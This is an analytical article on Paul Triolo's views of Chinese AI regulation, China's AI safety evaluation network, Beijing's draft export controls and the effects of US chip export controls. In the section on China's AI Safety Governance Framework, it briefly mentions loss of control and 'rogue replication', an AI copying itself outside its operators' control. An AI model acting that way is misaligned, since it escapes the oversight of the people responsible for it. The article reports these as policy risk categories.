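# Paul Triolo's analysis of Chinese AI policy and US-China technology competition

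## Who is Paul Triolo, and what has he worked on?

Paul Triolo is an American analyst of Chinese technology policy and a partner at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, a consultancy that advises companies on politics and regulation. He thinks Chinese AI policy comes more from bargaining between ministries, and from companies that often act before the state does, than from a single planner. He argues that US limits on chip sales to China have greater downsides than their supporters acknowledge and push China to build its own chip industry. He also thinks Washington and Beijing can agree on some measures against AI risk despite their rivalry. He is worth reading partly because he trained as an engineer, analysed Chinese technology for the US government for more than 25 years, and works from the Chinese documents himself.

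A few terms come up throughout these debates. Export controls are government rules that ban the sale of listed goods, software or know-how to foreign buyers, or require a license for it. Decoupling is the deliberate separation of the US and Chinese technology industries. Compute is the processing power needed to train and run AI models. A frontier model is among the most capable AI models of its time. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify, because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are public.

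### From chip testing to government

Triolo earned a degree in electrical engineering at Penn State and started out at a semiconductor testing firm in Silicon Valley, according to DGA Group's *Paul Triolo*, his official biography. Table.Media's *Paul Triolo* (2022), a short profile, traces his interest in China to a New York Times story about the country's rise that he read in 1987, when he was working in the chip industry, translating from Russian and starting a degree in international relations. In an interview for CSIS's *Paul Triolo*, published by the Washington think tank where he was then a non-resident associate, he called Silicon Valley his "ticket to government work" because policymakers wanted to hear from someone who understood the industry they were making policy about.

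He stayed in government for more than 25 years. According to a 2018 biography at ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, he provided analytic support to the president and took the lead in drafting several "national estimates", formal government assessments, on Chinese innovation, industrial policy and cyberspace. The biography does not name an agency. He then joined Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, and founded its geo-technology practice, which the firm dates to 2016. By the end of 2022 he had moved to Albright Stonebridge, where he now leads work on technology policy.

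Both halves of this training show in his writing. When Triolo analyzes a Chinese policy, he tends to ask which office wrote it and what that office stands to gain. For Chinese chip targets, he asks whether anyone can get the machines and run them well enough to make chips at a profit.

### DigiChina

Much of Triolo's early public work on Chinese rules appeared through DigiChina, a project that translates Chinese technology policy documents into English and explains them. Its editor, Graham Webster, said in the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Q&A with Graham Webster of the Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance* that it began as an informal effort by people at several think tanks, consultancies and universities. They wanted to explain Chinese laws and official language to readers who don't know Chinese. They then approached New America, a Washington think tank, which hosted the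 project, and the first work came out in July 2017. In a notice carried by DigiChina, New America announced a $250,000 grant from a Harvard and MIT fund for AI ethics and said that 12 scholars from 10 organisations had contributed by then.

Triolo was an early contributor to DigiChina, but it is unclear whether he was a co-founder. He took part from the project's first month, as one of three translators of a set of draft rules dated 10 July 2017, and by 2018 he was a fellow at New America. Webster named Rogier Creemers, a scholar of Chinese law at Leiden University, as one of the co-founders and did not mention Triolo. New America's notice describes the project as emerging "organically" from a group and singles out no one. Triolo's biography at DigiChina does not call him a founder either.

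Stanford University and New America ran DigiChina together for a time. All new work has appeared at Stanford since March 2021, and the editors republished the older material there that October, as New America explained in *Visit digichina.stanford.edu for new and updated DigiChina publications* (2021). The Ford Foundation became the project's main funder.

Webster argues that the work is worthwhile because people in Washington often call Chinese technology policy secret when much of it is public, in Chinese. Contributors choose official texts and publish English translations, often with a separate essay on what the text changes and who is behind it. Those July 2017 rules show why the essays matter. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content and now of generative AI services, drafted them to protect "critical information infrastructure", networks whose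 failure could gravely harm national security or the economy. Webster, Triolo and Creemers produced DigiChina's *Critical Information Infrastructure Security Protection Regulations (Draft for Comment)* (2017), a plain English text of the draft.

DigiChina's companion essay, *China's Ambitious Rules to Secure 'Critical Information Infrastructure'* (2017), appeared four days after the date on the draft. It highlighted two articles for foreign companies. Article 18 listed the covered sectors so broadly that firms such as Alibaba and Tencent would probably fall under the rules, and Article 19 gave officials wide discretion over which operators counted. The essay also added context that a translation could not, by placing the draft within a continuing struggle between CAC and the Ministry of Public Security, the police ministry, over who controls cybersecurity. A company with a security certificate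 under the police ministry's older scheme might not know whether CAC would honour it.

### The 2017 AI plan

On 20 July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. Creemers, Webster, Triolo and Elsa Kania, an analyst of Chinese technology and defence, had translated it into English by 1 August. New America called this the first complete English translation. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) puts added words in square brackets. Webster later changed "Next Generation" in the title to "New Generation" to match the project's other work.

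The State Council set goals in three steps:

| By | Goal for Chinese AI | Core AI industry | Related industries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | In step with advanced levels worldwide | over 150 billion yuan | over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Some technologies and applications lead the world | over 400 billion yuan | over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | The world's primary AI innovation centre | over 1 trillion yuan | over 10 trillion yuan |

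Foreign attention focused on the 2030 goal. English readers with the full text could also see its frank admission that China lacked major original results in basic theory and core algorithms, lacked high-end chips, and had far too few leading researchers. Under the text's "Market-Dominant" principle, companies choose the technical route while the government plans, supports and regulates. The timetable covered rules as well as industry, with ethical norms and regulations in some areas by 2020 and a first set of AI laws and safety assessments by 2025.

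People in American security policy used the translation. In *Understanding China's AI Strategy*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Gregory Allen (2019) thanked Triolo and other translators for "extremely valuable work". The online text from CNAS (2019) gives the plan's lines on AI as "a new focus of international competition" in DigiChina's exact wording, as an example of mainstream Chinese views. The China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research body, republished the translation in *In Their Own Words*.

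Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017) each contributed a part to *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, an essay published with their translation of the plan. Creemers compared the plan to a "Santa's list" with little on how to reach its goals, and thought some phrases were there only to soothe officials whose consent the drafters needed. He also warned against dismissing it, since drafting such a plan uses up political capital and funding follows. Kania took the ambition more at face value and thought China might eventually overtake the United States.

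Triolo and Webster's part examined the bureaucracy. They thought the plan had been shaped by the Ministry of Science and Technology, which was losing influence. The ministry had tied AI to nearly every other programme it ran and would gain a new office to promote the plan. They noted that the coordinating group in charge sometimes competed with the one above CAC. They doubted that officials would lead in substance, because private companies held the data and could pay for the talent. China would probably be among the leaders in several AI applications by 2030, they wrote, though "it may not be a government plan that makes the difference". Six months later, in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, Triolo and Goodrich (2018) similarly argued that the technology giants had invested heavily well before the state set any targets, and that the bureaucracy was only then "lurching into motion".

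This is an early form of the argument that runs through Triolo's later work on regulation. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) date the top leadership's close attention to AI from that same year, 2017, which is a little hard to square with the account of a fading ministry looking for relevance. Both can be true, because a ministry looking for a role has every reason to write down what the leaders already want. But a reader who took only the bureaucratic part of Triolo and Webster's account would have underrated how much the plan mattered.

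### The Eurasia Group reports

At Eurasia Group, Triolo wrote for companies and investors, and the reports are broader than the DigiChina essays. The firm's first large study of Chinese AI during his time there was *AI in China*, a December 2017 white paper with Kai-Fu Lee, an AI researcher and venture investor. Its main finding was that China lagged in some parts of AI and was leaping ahead of the United States in others. Much of the case for China rested on data. GZERO Media (2017), the firm's publishing arm, cited the paper's figures that China had three times as many mobile phone users as the United States, ten times as many online food orders and fifty times the volume of mobile payments. Triolo and Webster had already observed in August that this advantage was limited, because much AI depends on data tied to one language, culture or place, and an excellent Chinese-language product might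 not sell elsewhere.

In November 2018, Triolo's team at Eurasia Group (2018) forecast that China would probably gain some first-mover advantage in 5G, the mobile standard then about to go into service. Eurasia Group's *The Digital Silk Road* (2020), published in April 2020 with Triolo listed first among its contacts, examined China's programme of digital projects abroad. It found that Beijing increasingly used the programme to build influence in developing countries and to open markets for Chinese technology firms.

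Eurasia Group's *The Geopolitics of Semiconductors* (September 2020), which Triolo wrote with his colleague Kevin Allison, matters most for his later views. They noted that only TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea were then making chips in volume at 7 nanometres, the most advanced generation in commercial use. China had earmarked more than $200 billion for the industry, but its leading contract chipmaker, SMIC, was still three to five years behind. To go much further, SMIC needed extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. Only ASML of the Netherlands sold them, and the US was pressing the Dutch to keep them out of China. Triolo and Allison concluded that Chinese firms were unlikely to reach the top tier of chipmaking within a decade.

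From this, Triolo and Allison concluded in 2020 that US controls worked, in the sense that they did damage, but that their drawbacks would keep growing. By cutting Huawei, China's largest telecoms company, off from TSMC, Washington had gained an advantage in persuading allies to keep Huawei out of their 5G networks. Limits on chipmaking equipment would also delay Chinese self-sufficiency. But they expected the same pressure to speed up decoupling, give Chinese firms a reason to design American parts out of their products, and push Beijing to build a separate system of research and production. American toolmakers would also lose the Chinese revenue that funded their next generation of machines.

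The decade in their forecast has four years left. In August 2026, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues still rated the "G7+" countries dominant in semiconductors in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a study from the research firm Rhodium Group. That fits the forecast so far. They also rated China and the G7+ at parity in AI models, so Chinese developers have caught up in models without an equally strong chip industry.

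### Clients and the question of interest

Triolo advises companies affected by these policies for a living. His biography at The Cairo Review, a policy journal, describes this work most fully. He is "client lead" for several large and medium-sized AI clients, some of which develop AI while others use it, and he helps companies organise themselves to deal with regulators in the European Union, the United States and China. At Eurasia Group he also worked closely with pension funds, hedge funds and sovereign wealth funds. The biography does not identify any of these clients.

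The work gives him access that a university researcher would struggle to get, because companies that have to comply with a rule find out early how officials apply it, and they talk to their advisers. Triolo has also joined Track 2 dialogues with China, which are unofficial talks between experts that run alongside or in place of government ones. *Paul Triolo*, a profile from the 21st Century China Center at the University of California San Diego, lists semiconductors, export controls, AI and data governance among the subjects of these dialogues.

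His consulting work may also give him a stake in the debate over trade controls. Many technology companies lose sales when governments restrict trade with China, and a consultancy that helps clients in the US and China has reason to stay on good terms with both governments. Someone in that position could unintentionally give more weight to the costs of controls than to their benefits.

None of this shows that he slants his analysis to suit his clients. They may want different things: a chipmaker loses revenue under export controls, while an American model developer may be glad that its Chinese rivals are short of compute, and a hedge fund mostly wants accurate forecasts. The 2020 report gave Washington credit for a pressure campaign that cost the chip industry money. When CSIS asked him which sectors American policymakers should watch in 2022, he urged Congress to pass the CHIPS Act, which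 would subsidise chip factories in the United States. Chipmakers stood to receive that money, but the idea also had broad support in both parties, so his support for it is weak evidence about his motives.

Readers cannot tell when a client has a financial stake in a particular point. That is a reason to give more weight to Triolo's claims about published rules, chip output and company results, which anyone can check, than to his reports of private conversations.

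## How does Triolo explain China's regulation of AI?

Triolo thinks no single body in Beijing is in charge of AI. He argues this most fully in *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a June 2026 Asia Society briefing he wrote with Alvin Graylin. They call the Chinese system "fragmented by design", meaning that agencies push overlapping agendas and keep one another in check. In their account, Xi Jinping has reinforced this since the 2022 party congress by dividing responsibility for AI among several senior leaders.

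### Which agency does what

Matt Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, drew his own map of the bureaucracy after Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start government talks on AI. He and the roadmap's authors mostly agree on the division of labour:

| Body | Main work on AI |
| --- | --- |
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Writes and enforces most binding rules, including those on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI |
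| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Sets industrial policy and technical standards, co-signs CAC's rules, and oversees testing institutes such as CAICT |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Plans the economy and computing infrastructure, and coordinates AI policy across ministries |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Funds research and advises the leadership on where AI is heading |
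| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Represents China in AI diplomacy |
| Ministry of Commerce | Controls technology exports |
| Ministry of Public Security | Polices cybercrime and companies' network security |
| Ministry of State Security | Gathers intelligence and helps test for software vulnerabilities |
| People's Liberation Army | Handles military uses and risks |

CAC has direct access to China's top leadership because it serves as the office of a party commission chaired by Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff. CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the party's Propaganda Department, and Triolo and Graylin see this overlap as tying AI regulation to the control of information.

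According to Sheehan, the NDRC got its coordinating role after ChatGPT alarmed the leadership. Beijing never announced the role, and he can't tell how well it works, but since mid-2023 the NDRC has appeared second among the signatories of key regulations. Triolo and Graylin add that the NDRC focuses much more on data centres and industrial policy than on the safety of frontier models.

The science ministry has lost influence over regulation, much as Triolo and Webster expected in 2017. Sheehan finds that it has played a smaller part in domestic rules since a reorganisation in 2023. It led the early push for ethics reviews of sensitive research, but MIIT had taken over by the time the final regulation came out in 2025. The foreign ministry speaks for China abroad but lacks the technical staff, rank and budget to direct the other agencies. The police ministry still overlaps with CAC on cybersecurity,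 nine years after Triolo wrote about their struggle over critical infrastructure.

How fragmented China's AI regulation is depends on what Beijing is trying to regulate. Oversight of online content and public AI services is not very fragmented. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a Washington think tank, called CAC the clear bureaucratic leader in this area, and Sheehan still labels it "The Regulator". Oversight of dangerous capabilities in frontier models is much more fragmented. Triolo and Graylin could find no agency with both the skill to test a model and the authority to act on the result, and they see a similar gap in Washington.

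### How a chatbot gets approved

The main obligations for a company opening a new chatbot to the public in China come from CAC's Interim Measures on generative AI, issued in July 2023. Companies must assess and file any service that could sway public opinion or mobilise people, which nearly any public chatbot could.

The Measures require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and to prevent output that, for example, incites subversion or undermines national unity. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* explains that developers therefore have to start by keeping politically sensitive material out of the training data, and also build filters to block forbidden answers.

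The next step is testing, which CAC requires before deployment. Much of the detail comes from two bodies under CAC, the national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260) and CNCERT, which coordinates responses to cyber incidents. The company assesses the security of its own system and files with CAC's algorithm registry, which collects information on how developers train their algorithms. The Carnegie Endowment thought the registry would be useful because officials could reuse it for each new regulation.

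Triolo and Graylin describe this filing as the main clearance for generative AI services. CAC also works with CNCERT and with emergency-response bodies linked to MIIT and the police ministry.

China's system is stricter than the American one in one respect. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models only by voluntary agreement and can't block a release, whereas a Chinese company must go through CAC before it launches. But CAC set up its tests mainly to find political content, so officials would have learned little from them about whether a chatbot could help someone write malware.

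### One word for safety and security

The word *anquan* can also confuse foreign readers because it means both "safety" and "security". Sheehan translates the name of a new TC260 group as the "AI Safety/Security Working Group" because English has no single word for it. An official who promises AI *anquan* could be thinking of censorship, hacking, or a system that escapes human control. Triolo says the word has more often referred to public safety and social stability.

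He thinks this is starting to change, and the strongest written evidence is the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260 and CNCERT issued it in September 2024 and released version 2.0 on 15 September 2025. Version 2.0 explicitly covers loss of control and misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also introduces a system for grading risks. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the framework mentions "rogue replication", in which an AI copies itself outside its operators' control. The post also cites China's 2025 national emergency plan, which put AI security incidents in the same category as earthquakes and epidemics.

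The framework only lists risks, though, so its effect depends on whether officials turn it into tests that companies must pass. Sheehan reports that TC260 is using the framework to guide batches of new technical standards, and that the new working group is leading many of them. If CAC required models to be tested for dangerous capabilities before release, China would have much of the frontier-model review that Triolo finds missing.

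### Triolo's account of the 2026 World AI Conference

Britain and the United States each have a government body that evaluates frontier models, and for about two years foreign observers asked what China's equivalent was. The closest match was the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched around the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It is a network of existing institutions, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, and CAICT. Several of its members test models, but the network itself does not.

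After attending the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai in July 2026, Triolo thought this may have been the wrong question. In his part of *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), he argues that Beijing is assembling a distributed network whose members do different parts of the job. He saw the same pattern in semiconductors, quantum technology and biotechnology.

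The Shanghai AI Laboratory builds the evaluation tools. Triolo calls it perhaps China's most technically capable evaluator, which he thinks is because it trains its own large models, including the InternLM family. A model's developers can examine its checkpoints (versions saved during training) and the activity inside the network as well as its answers, which are all that outside testers see. Developers also learn how safety training changes a model's other abilities, and they know how a benchmark becomes useless once its questions leak into the training data.

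The laboratory's main product for this work is OpenCompass, which runs hundreds of benchmarks on open and proprietary models so that researchers can compare one generation with the next. At the conference, the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, presented a single process for testing capabilities, safety, tool use and agent behaviour throughout a model's life. Triolo took this as a sign that the laboratory now treats safety as an engineering problem and no longer mainly as content moderation or compliance.

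Researchers in Beijing work on which risks to test for, and why. Tsinghua's institute has focused on international evaluation standards and on "maturity models", which rate how developed an organisation's safety practices are. Zeng Yi, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, leads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. His group has expanded its work to autonomous agents and catastrophic or even existential risks, partly through a set of tests called ForesightSafety Bench.

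Triolo also called the reference to AI safety in Xi's opening speech "groundbreaking". A leading safety researcher joked to him that Xi's comments "could have been written by me". Compliance Week reported that Xi called for monitoring and emergency response systems to keep AI "always under human control".

Triolo writes that China still has to combine its strengths into a trusted national capability for independent evaluation. The Shanghai laboratory develops frontier models, receives government support and operates commercially, so it would be judging its own competitors. He found little public evidence that it has legal authority to demand pre-release access to models from companies such as Alibaba, Tencent or DeepSeek, or that its results automatically affect whether regulators approve a model.

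That is a large concession, because people who asked about a Chinese safety institute mostly wanted to know who evaluates the most powerful models before release. Triolo shows convincingly that China has more evaluation talent than many foreigners assumed, but he still can't name a body responsible for those evaluations. The June roadmap addressed the question more directly. It described Beijing as lacking "a clearly empowered frontier-AI risk evaluator" and expressed hope that talks with Washington would push China to concentrate testing in a few CnAISDA members with real power.

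There is also some doubt about whether anyone planned the network this way. Triolo writes that the distributed model "is not an accident", but Sheehan describes a less orderly origin for CnAISDA. In 2024 China wanted to join an international network of AI safety institutes, and foreign contacts told Chinese experts that it would need its own institute to be considered. Agencies then competed to own the new body, and the government settled on an association of existing ones, which Sheehan's sources say sits under the NDRC. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw CnAISDA as an example of foreign ideas about AI safety taking a local form. Sheehan's account looks more like the bargaining between ministries that Triolo usually describes. If it's right, competition between agencies may have shaped the network more than any deliberate plan did.

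### What Graylin heard at the same conference

Graylin attended the same conference and came away less impressed. In his part of the report, he writes that China's frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority. Developers follow the government's rules and already find them burdensome. His contacts close to the regulators said "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. He found little attention to chemical, biological or nuclear misuse, and said loss of control was largely absent from the laboratories' priorities.

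Much of this is compatible with Triolo's account, because a country can have serious safety researchers in public institutes while its companies do little more than the filing requires. Triolo wrote mostly about a state-backed laboratory, a university institute and a research group under the Academy of Sciences. Graylin's finding about compliance concerns the companies that build most of the leading models, and he acknowledges that loss of control is "gaining attention in some safety institutions".

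Triolo and Graylin disagree about how the Chinese state approaches AI safety. Triolo thinks official ideas of *anquan* (safety or security) are widening and that China has largely settled the debate over whether frontier AI needs dedicated safety institutions. Graylin thinks regulators remain focused on content and that proposals built around loss of control are unlikely to persuade them. Sheehan, whose view falls between theirs, says CAC spent most of the past five years on political content but in roughly the last two years has also taken up psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and the risks of agents.

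Graylin's account is probably closer to what companies face today, though Triolo's may be closer to where the rules are heading. Neither has decisive evidence. Triolo relies heavily on speeches and presentations by people who work on AI safety, but these don't show that anyone delayed or changed a model. Graylin relies on conversations with people he does not name. The two had described Framework 2.0 together a month earlier, so they seem to disagree less about what Chinese officials have written than about how much it affects what those officials do.

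### Limits on foreign access to Chinese models

Ten days before the conference opened, Reuters reported that other parts of the bureaucracy were discussing limits on overseas access to China's most advanced AI models. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), the version published in The Straits Times, cites three people who described a month of meetings between officials and technology companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The commerce ministry led the talks, and NDRC officials attended. They discussed limiting access to both closed and more open models, but the scope was still undecided and might include only future releases.

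Triolo advised against reading too much into this. On aiproem's podcast *Paul Triolo on Chinese labs makings chips, SMIC, Huawei*, recorded the week before the conference, he called the discussions preliminary and thought the headline was premature. He believed that officials were still learning how companies judge dangerous capabilities and had not decided which models to control, or how, but he expected them to act eventually. Trivium China was more confident about Beijing's aim in *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026). Its analysts noted that Washington was working with American developers to control the release of models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which is very good at finding software flaws, and thought Beijing wanted a similar power.

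At the conference, lab leaders told Graylin that they faced no government pressure to stop releasing open weights. He thought this could be because the companies did not yet know about the restriction, officials disagreed among themselves, or the restriction would be narrower than a general move to closed models.

The last of these fits a later move by the commerce and science ministries, which on 16 October published a draft revision of China's catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or restricted. According to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026), 23 of the draft's 40 new entries concern AI, including core technologies for large language models, AI chip design, and AI that writes malicious code or helps find software vulnerabilities. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export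 controls* (2026), the ban would cover the core technologies of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence, critical infrastructure or core government work.

The commerce ministry left most ordinary commercial routes open:

| How the technology reaches foreign users | Treatment in the draft |
| --- | --- |
| Through an app, a website, an online software service or an API (a connection for other programs) | Outside the controls |
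| Already public through open-source release or academic papers | Outside the controls |
| On the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Eligible for easier licensing |
| Through other exports of open-source AI technology | Eligible for easier licensing |
| In a local installation overseas that transfers restricted technology | Subject to restriction |

Companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek could therefore keep selling access to their models worldwide. The next open-weight release is the hard case. Weights that are already public are exempt, but the first release of a powerful new model may still need a licence, even if officials grant it automatically. Compliance Week had predicted that open weights would be Beijing's hardest decision, because they can't be recalled once released and are China's most successful way of spreading its AI abroad.

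Public comment closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have issued a final catalogue by early December. But exporters have had to register certain technology transfers since 16 October, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Yicai Global adds that this requirement covers transfers already under way.

Triolo was right in July that Beijing had not settled on a policy, but he made the matter sound further off than it was, since a detailed draft followed in just over three months. The draft supports his broader picture of the bureaucracy, because the commerce and science ministries issued it rather than CAC. The NDRC had also acted in this area in April, when it ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a Chinese-founded AI start-up.

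The draft covers some of the dangers that CAC's filing system was slow to address, but only when the technology leaves the country. CAC is still the main hurdle for a Chinese company that wants to offer customers in China a model that finds software vulnerabilities.

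## Does Triolo think US chip export controls have worked?

Triolo thinks the controls have partly worked. In his view, they reduced China's ability to make advanced chips, but they slowed the progress of its AI models only a little and did a lot of damage elsewhere.

### From one company to a whole industry

The United States began with Huawei and later extended its controls to all of China's advanced chipmaking:

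| Date | What Washington did | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2019 | Put Huawei on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive US technology | Huawei lost Google's mobile services and wrote its own phone operating system |
| May 2020 | Extended its rules to chips that foreign factories make for Huawei | TSMC stopped making Huawei's chips that September |
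| October 2022 | Restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to all of China, and stopped Americans from supporting advanced Chinese factories without a licence | American toolmakers pulled out their staff |
| October 2023 | Tightened the limits | The rules now covered chips that Nvidia had redesigned for China, and some older ASML machines |
| December 2024 | Restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor | Huawei and Baidu had already stockpiled it |
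| December 2025 | Allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese buyers | Regulators approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips |
| November 2026 | Required a licence to ship top chips to overseas data centres with large Chinese clients | The rule takes effect in February 2027 |

One of the last two steps loosens the controls, and the other tightens them. Commerce used to refuse licences for cutting-edge chips by default, according to Pensalwar (2026) in Fortune's *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls*. It now reviews H200 sales case by case, and the government takes 25% of the revenue. With the November rule, Commerce aims to stop restricted users from renting computing power they can't buy, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026).

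Whether the controls have worked depends on what they were for. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs them, said the 2022 and 2023 rules restrict China's ability to buy or make chips "critical for military advantage". Triolo thinks the real motive was to slow the development of Chinese frontier models so that the United States would reach some advanced level of AI first.

On aiproem's podcast in July 2026, Triolo said nobody would dispute that the controls had held back Chinese production of chips as good as Nvidia's. But he put the gap between the leading American and Chinese models at only two or three months, and wondered whether a gap that small still mattered. He also wanted to count the costs to American companies and the effects of China's retaliation.

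### How his view changed between 2021 and 2024

Triolo used to expect more from the controls. In "The Future of China's Semiconductor Industry" (2021), published in the journal *American Affairs*, he predicted that Chinese chipmaking would be "essentially frozen at around fourteen nanometers" if Washington kept blocking extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. (Chipmakers name each generation after a length, and smaller is more advanced.) He thought SMIC might get some layers of a chip down to 7 nanometres with older machines, but would struggle to do so commercially.

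In August 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60, a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC. Triolo's next American Affairs article, *A New Era for the Chinese Semiconductor Industry* (2024), was mostly about how China was adapting. He now thought the most important effect of the controls was one he had expected in 2020, a huge incentive for Chinese and foreign companies to design out American technology. In *China's Semiconductor Industry Advances despite U.S. Export Controls*, a summary for the Washington think tank CSIS, he called the phone an "unsurprising result of adept adjustments", which is a little generous given what he had predicted three years earlier.

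By November 2024, in *The Evolution of China’s Semiconductor Industry under U.S. Export Controls*, Triolo saw Huawei as the leader of China's effort to build its chip industry. He also argued that comparing individual chips was becoming less useful because software, packaging and the links between chips mattered so much. He was too hopeful about at least the timing of a Chinese EUV machine. He thought one might allow trial production in 2026 and volume production by 2027, though he urged caution about both dates. In July 2026, Chinese contacts told Alvin Graylin that a usable machine was still about five years away.

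### Pushing older machines to 7 nanometres

Without EUV, SMIC relies on deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which can't print the finest patterns in one pass. It prints dense layers in several passes, which takes longer and creates more chances for error. Triolo wrote in 2024 that most industry observers saw 5 nanometres as the limit of this method.

The main drawback is low yield, the share of working chips on a wafer. Triolo said in July that SMIC gets yields above 90% for phone processors but much lower ones for AI chips, which are denser and more complicated. In 2024 he estimated that the yield for Huawei's Ascend AI chips had risen from about 20% that summer to about 40% in October, doubling capacity to roughly a million chips a year.

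Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose a factory processes 1,000 wafers a month and each has room for 60 AI chips, so that a perfect month would produce 60,000:

| Yield | Usable chips from 1,000 wafers | Wafers it takes to get 24,000 usable chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 12,000 | 2,000 |
| 40% | 24,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 54,000 | about 444 |

At a yield of 20%, the factory pays to process five chips for every one it can sell. Raising the yield to 40% would double the number of chips it can sell, just as adding an identical factory would.

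Triolo attributes SMIC's progress to engineering under pressure. In *Tech War or Phony War?*, Fuller (2023), who studies Chinese technology policy at Copenhagen Business School, blames loose licensing instead. According to Fuller, SMIC got around limits on its most advanced factory, in Shanghai, by ordering tools in the name of its older factories, even when only the Shanghai plant could plausibly use them. Other companies, some of them probably SMIC subsidiaries, ordered the spare parts. Fuller expected that strict licensing would eventually push SMIC back from 7 nanometres to 14 as its existing machines wore out.

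Triolo had also expected China to get stuck at 14 nanometres. His 2021 forecast may have correctly predicted the effect of strict controls but overestimated how strictly Washington would apply them. Fuller relies partly on anonymous industry sources, and SMIC still needed a lot of skill to make 7-nanometre chips with those machines. But if Fuller is right, the Mate 60 is only weak evidence that controls can't hold China back.

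### New customers for Chinese toolmakers

Triolo also thinks the controls created rivals for American toolmakers. In October 2022, Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research had to withdraw their American staff from SMIC and from the memory makers YMTC and CXMT. Dutch and Japanese companies could keep people on site until their contracts ended. Chinese toolmakers such as Naura and AMEC took over much of the work, and Triolo says they learned things from the American equipment that its owners would never have let them see.

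Triolo said in July that the Chinese toolmaker Naura and others had qualified to supply TSMC, Intel and Micron, which would have been inconceivable in 2022. This adds to his older worry that US companies are losing revenue in China.

Fuller's figures suggest that the shift started earlier. In deposition, the step that lays thin films on a wafer, local suppliers' share of Chinese foundries' purchases rose from 8.5% in 2020 to 25% in the first ten months of 2022. Almost all of that period came before the American engineers left. The gains were mostly in older generations of chips and less critical steps, and Chinese companies had made very little progress in lithography or in the inspection tools that help raise yields. Applied Materials and Lam Research were also selling to China on a large scale again by the third quarter of 2023.

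A broader objection is that China wanted its own chip industry long before the controls. According to Triolo's 2021 article, chips had been in every five-year plan since 1991, Beijing set up a national investment fund for them in 2014, and in 2018 it launched a project to replace mostly American components in critical information systems.

Triolo argues that Chinese companies largely ignored the official targets and bought the best equipment they could get until the controls made that risky. This seems mostly right. Fuller reports that the national fund spent most of its first round on chip factories. It gave significant money to toolmakers only in the second, as Washington was tightening its restrictions on Huawei. Beijing would have sought independence anyway, but the controls probably changed where it spent the money and made companies much more willing to help.

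### Huawei's software and larger clusters

Chinese AI developers also need software that makes domestic chips easy to use. Most of them learned on CUDA, Nvidia's set of libraries and programming tools, and few want to give it up. Huawei's alternative is CANN. At the 2025 World AI Conference (WAIC), companies told Triolo privately that they had instructions to use Huawei hardware but couldn't offer services of the same quality with it.

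A year later he thought the difference was shrinking. Huawei was making CANN more compatible with CUDA, with help from DeepSeek, whose engineers are good enough to program chips directly. He expected Chinese companies to keep using Nvidia for some training and to move more of their inference (running finished models for users) to Huawei. Triolo wrote in the WAIC report by Graylin and colleagues that the Chinese developer Zhipu had already trained a version of its GLM-5.2 model on Huawei's chips.

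Triolo doesn't think H200 sales remove the pressure on Chinese companies to switch from Nvidia. OpenAI can plan to replace each generation of Nvidia chips with the next, but a Chinese company that buys H200s doesn't know whether Washington will let it buy their successors, so it has good reason to support Huawei as well.

Huawei makes up for weaker chips partly by using more of them. Its Atlas 950 links up to 8,192 Ascend chips with shared memory, so they behave more like one computer. Huawei first showed it at WAIC in July 2026 and scheduled the full system for the fourth quarter. In the WAIC report, Triolo wrote that it could be a "game changer" once leading developers had tested it. He expected the first users to be Huawei itself, state-backed clouds, telecoms operators and others that need a fully domestic system.

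Graylin was more reserved. Practitioners at the conference repeatedly told him that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the best foreign ones, and one described them as "less than" the H100, an older Nvidia chip. He thinks large clusters are an expensive but workable way to speed up training, and much less effective at lowering the cost of each answer.

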